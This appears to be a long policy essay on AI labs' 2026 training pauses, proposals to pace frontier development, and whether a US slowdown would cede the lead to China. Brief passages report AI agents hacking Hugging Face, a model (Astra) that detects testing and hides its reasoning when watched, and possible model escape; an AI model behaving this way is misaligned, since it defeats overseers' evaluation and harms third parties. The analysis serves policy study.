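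Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably lowered OpenAI's rank, since the model was meant to improve on one that had recently tied for first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its score, so it's unclear whether it would have beaten Fable 5.2 or Carbon. Anthropic had also taken the lead before October, when OpenAI had planned to release the model. OpenAI's researchers kept access to the model, so the company may have lost less ground in research than in the public ranking.

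The two training pauses can explain little of the change. They lasted 25 days in total, and the frontier usually advances by about one ECI point in that time, so OpenAI would have lost only about one point even if it had made no progress during the pauses.

No careless lab benefited either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety grades close to OpenAI's in July, so if OpenAI's caution let them overtake it, the loss to safety was small.

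### Google's fall and return

Google's ranking changed far more than OpenAI's over the same months, for reasons mostly unrelated to any lab's pause. Google's chief executive had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, its planned flagship, would arrive in June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the model was still unreleased by early September and that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI, which had just paused its training, was tied for first.

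SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, published in August, blamed Google falling behind on staff leaving its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. It put the odds of Google ever having the best model again at zero. On 30 September, after Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, Artificial Analysis again ranked Google among the top three labs. By mid-November, Google had the second and third best models.

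OpenAI's pauses did not cause this recovery. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Gemini 4 was already in pretraining in July, so Google had committed to it before OpenAI slowed down. At most, the pauses and the shelved release made it easier for Google to finish ahead of OpenAI.

Google's case shows that a large lab can drop to tenth place through ordinary management problems and return to second ten weeks later. Google could wait because its search and cloud businesses fund its research. A lab that depends on investors, such as Anthropic, might not have ten weeks to recover, so Google's return is better evidence of how fast rankings change than of how safely Anthropic could fall behind.

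### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic announced its delay about two weeks after Neon came out, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was first and Google was close behind. The delay therefore can't have caused Google's gains. Those gains were a reason not to delay, but Anthropic delayed anyway, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not obviously require it to wait with a rival that close.

OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents, but Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the rules he wants for the whole industry. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't see how much.

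On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Anthropic therefore can't assume that its closest American rival will also wait six weeks.

The delay could set Anthropic back in public rankings by more than the two or three days Lifland estimates, because customers buy finished models. If the postponed run's model comes out six weeks late and the research done in the meantime adds nothing to it, Anthropic will lose about 1.6 ECI points relative to rivals for that time. Better methods should recover some of this loss.

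Which lab leads this winter will be weak evidence of how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Leading models have kept first place on the ECI for a median of about seven weeks, so Fable 5.2 may well lose its position during the six-week delay for unrelated reasons. Anthropic can also keep releasing models from earlier runs, as OpenAI did in September. The delay will not affect Anthropic's standing until the postponed run's model would otherwise have gone on sale.

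## Whether competing companies can slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone to pause in 2026, without a promise that the other would wait. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when competing AI companies could rely on one another to take care.

### When cooperation makes sense

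In their model, a company cooperates if it puts an acceptable amount of work into safety, and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating companies still compete on everything else. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. The company's payoff is

- *a* if both cooperate,
- *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects,
- *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates,
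- *d* if both defect.

It should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of five conditions therefore makes cooperation more likely: companies trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot when everyone takes care (high *a*), lose little if a rival cheats (high *b*), gain little by cheating (low *c*), and would do badly if everyone cheated (low *d*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's payoff is 10 if both companies cooperate (*a*), 0 if it cooperates and its rival defects (*b*), 8 if it defects and its rival cooperates (*c*), and 3 if both defect (*d*). The company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. If *c* is 9.5 instead of 8, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure. If *c* is more than 10, it should defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. Even a modest penalty can greatly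 reduce the trust needed. In the original case, a fine of 2 for any company that defects lowers *c* to 6 and *d* to 1, which reduces the threshold from 60 per cent to 20.

Of the conditions that help AI companies slow down together, fear of what happens if everyone races has strengthened the most. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Companies also say they would gain from pacing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's September proposal.

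If a company's rivals break an agreement to slow down, how far it falls behind depends on how long it waits. OpenAI did not visibly fall behind when it paused for two weeks in August, but a lab that waited six months while its rivals continued would probably be overtaken by several of them.

Competing labs have little trust in each other and a strong temptation to break an agreement to slow down. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder between close frontrunners, because each gains more by breaking a deal. Anthropic and OpenAI were only three weeks apart in August.

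Companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, but Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress makes the situation more like a game that companies play only once. If rapid recursive self-improvement begins, a deal that had worked for years could fail within months.

Other industries have regulated themselves with mixed success. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues report that the institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties. The nuclear companies also had an easier task than AI labs, since most supplied separate regions and so didn't compete for customers.

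Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists worked out how to handle the risks of new DNA technologies, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The Boeing case shows that commercial pressure can undermine safety even in a regulated industry, though it involved one company cutting corners rather than competitors breaking an agreement.

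### What the companies have promised

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A leader that could count on this would have one fewer rival, so it could take more time. But OpenAI itself judges whether another project is close enough and careful enough. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic after Anthropic took first place on the ECI in June 2026.

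Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees from across every American frontier AI company have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Doing so required little of them, because the signatories want companies to be able to slow down later and aren't asking any company to slow down now.

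In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps: embedded evaluators (the outsiders with employee-like access), coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Unlike banking supervisors, who have legal authority, AI evaluators so far depend on the company's permission.

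Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders could hardly have measured this speedup from released models. It is close to the doubling that Anthropic's scaling policy treats as a sign of a "highly capable" model.

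At the end of September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. It covers more American developers than any other step, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

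Two proposals on 30 November did address speed. Amodei listed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
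4. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier, by holding back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that each lab prove that its safeguards work before passing a capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

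| Step | Who has to do what | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI must help a careful project that gets close to AGI first | None so far |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nobody has to do anything | None |
| Embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI give outsiders access | None directly, but they could check a limit |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies voluntarily accept controls and auditors | None |
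| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Nobody, unless they become law | Would slow every developer under the law |
| Altman and Brockman's two principles, November 2026 | Nobody, unless labs agree on a limit | Depends on the limit |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic waits, as an experiment | Slows Anthropic slightly |

The steps that have changed behaviour are the arrangements for evaluators, OpenAI's safety cases before major training runs, and each lab's self-imposed delay. During its delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, by its own count. It also held back full internal use of one frontier model. Each company took its steps alone and can undo them without the other's agreement. The closest thing to a deal is OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators.

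The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Altman had said that pacing does not mean stopping, so by his definition this isn't hypocrisy. But if a lab can pace itself and still release models, nobody can tell from releases alone whether it is pacing itself, so any common limit needs something that outsiders can check.

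### Waiting periods

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of limit on the speed of development, all of which apply inside the lab. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that rules that only restrict the release of finished models do not slow the growth of capabilities.

Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab that finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the period. People at the lab could continue their research, with help from older models. Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a lab from immediately using a new model to work on its successor.

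An inspector would have to know which model did which work, and only someone with access to the company's internal records could find out. A lab could also give a new model permitted tasks, such as safety research or writing software for customers, and later reuse the results to build that model's successor.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a significantly more capable model. Suppose it applied to any model at least 3 ECI points better than the lab's previous one. At the frontier's usual pace, a lab that finished a model every seven weeks would gain about 2 points each time and would never have to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that was subject to a waiting period.

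### Caps on research compute

A cap would limit the computing power a lab uses for experiments, for AI systems that do research, and for final training runs. It would not cover the chips that serve customers, so people could keep using existing models.

A fixed cap on research compute gets tighter over time. In Gan's model, a lab's total compute doubles every six months. If its research compute were frozen at today's level, the lab would have a quarter of what it would otherwise have after one year, and a sixteenth after two. Better methods would offset part of this by letting the lab get more out of the same chips each year.

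The main attraction of a limit on chips is that inspectors can count them without having to judge how dangerous a model is. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions or run AI systems that do research, so a lab could disguise research as customer service. It could also rent chips through another company. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would make the largest violations harder to hide.

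A cap would also narrow the gap between developers. If regulators set it at the leader's current level, smaller developers could keep growing until they reached it. The careful lab's lead would shrink, but no rival could then use a much larger supply of chips to get far ahead.

### Limits based on safety cases

The third approach lets a lab go at full speed until a model, or a planned training run, reaches a capability threshold. The lab must then present a convincing safety case before it continues. This is the idea behind Amodei's fifth principle and Altman and Brockman's proposal. It is appealing because labs wait only when safety has fallen behind.

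It requires a measure of capability that every lab accepts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log *p*(next token)).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. But labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 5.7. Measuring uncertainty per character instead would remove this difference.

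A limit based on perplexity would have other problems. In *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses much of the gain from reasoning. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model with reinforcement learning while its score barely changed. OpenAI also measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

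The safety argument is even harder to check than the capability score. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that when outside researchers tested Astra, about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding rule might have stopped the release, but only if the regulator treated an inconclusive result as a failure.

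### Where Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree

The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's first three principles and likes waiting periods, but wants longer ones. It disagrees with him about the fifth principle. Lifland prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models at capability thresholds. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects every such decision to involve a contested judgement because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

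This follows from a deeper disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that one or two extra years would help a great deal. If he is right, a lab could write an honest safety case after a fairly short wait. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, an honest safety case would fail for many years, and companies and regulators would be under heavy pressure to accept a weak one. A compute cap would still gain time, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to judge whether a model is safe.

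Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

The Astra tests support Lifland on which limit to use now. Regulators can't rely on a safety case if its evidence comes from a model that can detect when it is being tested. But a cap slows harmless research as well as dangerous research, and possibly safety work.

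Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that governments define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. A lab that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This targets the danger better than a general cap but depends on the same uncertain measurements. They also recommend faster work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could check that an agreement was being kept. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

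### Competition law

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply, and an agreement to improve products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Altman took a more relaxed view in September, saying, according to the Free Press Journal, that labs need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence in their work.

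The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Altman was talking about measures such as independent auditors and safety cases, which don't restrict any company's output, whereas a joint cap on research compute would. The practices that have spread so far are the kind Altman described. This suggests that the law is a real obstacle to limits on speed, although labs also have commercial reasons to avoid such limits.

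Askell and colleagues give a reason to treat safety differently from prices. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so the law has good reason to protect it, whereas a race that lowers safety can hurt both the companies and the public. This is a good argument for an exemption from competition law, but it doesn't mean labs already have one.

Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a government limit on how fast they develop AI have made no deal with each other. A lab can also announce its own rule and say when it would drop that rule, as Anthropic does in its scaling policy. Fudenberg and Koh's second model suggests that this can work between two firms when the danger is great enough. Such announcements also carry some legal risk if they start to look like offers to rivals.

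### The charge of a cartel

Even a legal agreement could serve the leading labs' interests. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said in July that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors through regulation or appearing to collude. He thought many worries about AI safety were justified, but some people might be using them, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. Suspicion grew when Dean Ball, who leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, said that open-weight models like Kimi K3 could undermine the leading labs' business.

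Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge that they are meant to protect his own company. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. But tests, audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its budget than a small one. Exempting developers far from the frontier would reduce that advantage.

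A fixed compute cap restricts the largest labs first, so it is a poor tool for leading labs that want to act as a cartel. But a ban on passing some capability threshold without government approval could protect them if they had already passed the threshold when the ban began, or if they had closer relations than their rivals with the agency that grants approval.

OpenAI has also been inconsistent about who should enforce a limit. In June it called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In July it opposed direct government regulation of models and preferred independent industry organisations. In September Altman welcomed a federal framework, but the November statement gave governments no role. Companies are most open to the charge of running a cartel when they control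 enforcement themselves.

### Developers outside the agreement

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI could have agreed between themselves to slow down somewhat without being overtaken, because the next developer was almost four months behind them. By mid-November Google had the second-best model on the Intelligence Index, so a deal without Google would have left it free to take first place within weeks. Hassabis's support for Amodei's plan is therefore important, although Google has not promised to limit its speed.

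Meta is a harder case because it kept going when OpenAI slowed down in August. A developer that does this weakens an agreement even if it never takes the lead, because it gives the members a reason to loosen their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows this.

A US law would bind Meta, xAI and every other developer in the United States, but not Chinese developers. Its supporters therefore have to show either that Chinese developers are too far behind to benefit from a US slowdown or that an agreement with China could cover them.

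### The president's opposition

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Congress can override a veto from him only with two thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. If they all voted for a speed limit, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them.

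Public opinion gives some Republicans a reason to join them. In the polls Wiblin cites, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Almost 80 per cent of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But AI was at most the fourth most important issue in the election, and people who support safety rules in general may not support a particular cap.

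Opponents of new rules can point to product liability as an alternative, and *ModelTalk* discusses whether it would be enough. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Askell and colleagues explain that liability might fail on its own because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Courts may also be too slow if AI advances quickly.

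Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass narrower measures with veto-proof majorities or attach them to must-pass bills. He suggests, for example, better protection of model weights against theft, compulsory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers. Congress could require labs to secure their weights before training more powerful models, which might delay some of them. Incident reports and whistleblower protection would not slow a lab down, but they would make it easier to catch a company that broke a limit it had accepted. Its rivals need that assurance before they accept a limit too.

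## Whether a slowdown in the United States would hand China the lead

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument a week later. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

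Amodei holds a milder version of this view. He would give up some of the American lead for safety, whereas Bessent wants to keep all of it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei as saying that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

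The objection assumes that Chinese developers would continue at their current pace if American ones slowed down, and that they don't need new American models to do so. It also assumes that the Chinese government would not hold them back for its own reasons.

### Chinese developers on their own

Beijing has slowed its AI developers before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie think tank says Chinese companies delayed new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The delays affected releases rather than research, and they were not a response to an American slowdown. They show that Beijing can slow its companies, but not that it would do so to match the United States.

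Qian thinks China's electricity and talent, which are often cited as reasons to expect it to speed up, would not change much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she argues that power is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. She also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese developers are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

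In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American developers if they could not build on the Americans' work. The estimate adds the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress (IFP) attributes to distillation to the seven-month lag between releases.

The estimate leaves out the two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead for unreleased models. Adding them raises the estimate to 15.5 months, or more if Chinese developers also benefit from following American labs in other ways. The time saved by distillation is the least certain part of the estimate. If distillation saves only three months, Chinese developers would be 10 months behind without it, or 12 counting unreleased models.

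### Limits on research inputs

In the first of ChinaTalk's two cases, the United States limits what its labs can put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because a lab that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

IFP's numbers give a rough idea of the cost. American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which is worth 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Halving American compute reduces the advantage to eight times, and

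lead in months = 12 × log 8 ÷ log 12.9 = 9.8.

Every further halving takes off another 3.25 months.

| Research compute American labs give up | Advantage left | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 4 months | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13.0 months | 9.0 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 7.7 months | 5.2 months |
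| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 5.8 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 2.5 months | None |

American labs could therefore give up half their research compute and stay ahead in every column, but this would gain little time. Halving their compute would delay their progress by 3.25 months, and each month of delay shortens their lead by a month unless Chinese developers slow down too.

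A fixed cap is harsher than a fixed share because it stops the labs' compute from growing. If American research compute stayed at today's level, Chinese compute grew 4.3-fold a year, and methods improved equally fast on both sides, Chinese labs would draw level after 23 months without distillation. If distillation had the same effect as quadrupling their compute, they would need 11 months. A two-year cap would therefore lose the lead either way. If a chip shortage slowed the growth of Chinese compute to threefold a year, Chinese labs would draw level after 15 months with distillation and 30 without, so the lead would survive a two-year cap only without distillation.

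The last column of the table is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that distillation remains worth 6.5 months however small the lead becomes, but a developer that has almost caught up has little left to copy. The effect of a slowdown should lie between the figures in the columns with and without distillation.

The assumption of equal methods could also be wrong in the other direction. If a rule stopped American labs from using AI in research, their methods would improve more slowly, while Chinese labs could keep automating their research. Chinese models are weaker, so this matters less now than it would if they could greatly speed up research.

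### Longer holds before release

In ChinaTalk's second case, American labs keep building at full speed but delay releasing each model so they can test it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it, because Chinese labs would have to wait for new models to learn from.

Suppose American labs are seven months ahead by release date, or nine months counting unreleased models, and they start holding each new model six months longer than usual before releasing it. The effect on their lead depends on how much of those six months Chinese developers also lose.

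| Delay to Chinese developers | Lead between releases | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The true lead doesn't shrink in any row, because American researchers keep working with the unreleased models. But the public would see only the lead in released models. If Chinese developers didn't depend on American models at all, they would appear to have almost caught up, and American labs would come under pressure to end the hold.

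A longer hold has diminishing returns because it can't delay Chinese developers by more than the time drafting saves them. They would eventually reach the same level with their own compute. If drafting saves them 6.5 months, a hold of 12 extra months would leave the best released American model at most 1.5 months ahead of the best Chinese one.

The calculation also assumes that American labs can pay for research while their best models earn nothing. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. If the loss forced them to halve their research compute, their lead would shrink by about three months, and the true lead in the first row would fall below six months. A long hold therefore preserves the lead only if investors keep funding the labs' research in the meantime.

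Holding a model back for longer gives outsiders more time to prepare for misuse, but it doesn't give researchers more time before they must control a dangerous model in their own data centres. The case that better protects the American lead therefore does less to address loss of control.

### Time from export controls

The United States can also gain time by slowing Chinese developers. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule took effect that targets the computing power they rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some existing operators have until 17 February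 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case.

Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that China rents nearly a quarter of its compute and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing the rented compute would raise the American compute advantage from 16 times to about 21 times and extend the American lead by a little over a month. Losing the smuggled chips as well would extend the lead by almost three months in total.

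ChinaTalk's headline estimate of six months is higher, probably in part because its model runs to the end of 2028, by which time Chinese companies would have rented much more compute. In that model, the rule delays China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute it stops, so a six-month delay requires stopping about half. The estimate is for compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in model capability because Chinese developers can still copy.

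The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in apps. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials read the exemption generously, much of the compute there could be exempt. The rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres in the United States.

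The first effects seem to have come quickly. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One person familiar with the matter blamed better defences against distillation for part of the delay and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, so the next would be due in January, but a person who knows its operations thinks it could slip to the middle of 2027. These accounts are anonymous, and the Moonshot estimate assumes the company loses all its overseas compute, though it is already looking for more in Europe.

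Public scores are consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the new rule and the defences against distillation don't explain the whole difference.

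Export controls may gain time now but have less effect later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

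If Chinese developers can no longer distil American models, their lag will grow towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates. But an American slowdown will then delay them less, because they will no longer depend on new American releases. A government that counts those months as both extra lead and delay from the slowdown is therefore counting them twice. Chip controls, unlike defences against distillation, increase the total of lead and delay.

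### How much time safety needs

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two without giving up the American lead, while the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland writes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

The estimates above allow a rough comparison with both views:

- The lead is about seven months between releases, or nine counting unreleased models.
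- Without drafting it would be up to 15.5 months.
- If the chip rule delayed Chinese models by the full six months that ChinaTalk estimates for compute, the total would be 21.5 months.

An extra year is therefore possible without China's agreement only if Chinese developers lose much of the help they get from American developers or a good deal of their compute. Two years is longer than even the most generous total, and using all of that total would leave the two countries level. Only the lower end of Amodei's range fits within the American lead.

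Amodei wants to use export controls to widen the United States' lead over China. Lifland points out that Amodei's November essay rarely mentions international coordination, as if a slowdown within the United States might be enough. In that essay, Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Lifland would pause American AI research before negotiating, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The plan is risky because the pause would shrink the lead that American labs would need if the talks failed. Six months of talks could use up two thirds of a nine-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers slowed down because they had no new models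 to copy.

Measuring China's lag more accurately won't show how much extra time safety work requires. If one year is enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long without China's cooperation. If the work takes many years, no plausible export controls would hold China back long enough, and its unwillingness to pause becomes a reason to negotiate with it.

Officials who want a bigger lead before slowing down rarely say how big. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast in June, Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". Three months later he said the United States couldn't pause. If no lead is ever large enough, the promised slowdown will never happen.

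### Talks with Beijing

Chinese officials and state media reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, also state-run, called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", as Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports. Chinese experts quoted by Qi thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to were trying to contain China.

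The proposal gave them some grounds for this reading. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to refuse China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He was therefore asking in the same essay for China's cooperation and for measures to keep it behind. Those measures lengthen the time available without an agreement, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. They could also become something to bargain with, although Amodei does not want to relax them.

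Still, China takes AI risk seriously, says Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium, but it rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference that AI must always remain under human control, ChinaTalk reports. Trivium suggests that a major security incident could change China's policy of releasing models openly. But judging by its conduct during COVID-19, China would be more likely to cut off outside access than to share what had happened.

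Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The White House says the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. They also discussed a regular dialogue on AI, which, according to Trivium, was due to begin in November. No public account of a first session seems to have appeared by early December.

Neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI. A hotline could still help if a model escaped in one country and attacked networks in the other, because each government would have a way to say that it hadn't ordered the attack. A joint slowdown would need much more, including a way for each side to check what the other's data centres were doing. Trump is also an obstacle, since he called efforts to make his administration slow down AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

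### Whether a lead in models is a lead in power

The objection assumes that losing the lead in AI models would mean losing power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a better model leads to military domination. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that can use them. China could be behind on every benchmark and still use AI in more factories and vehicles than the United States.

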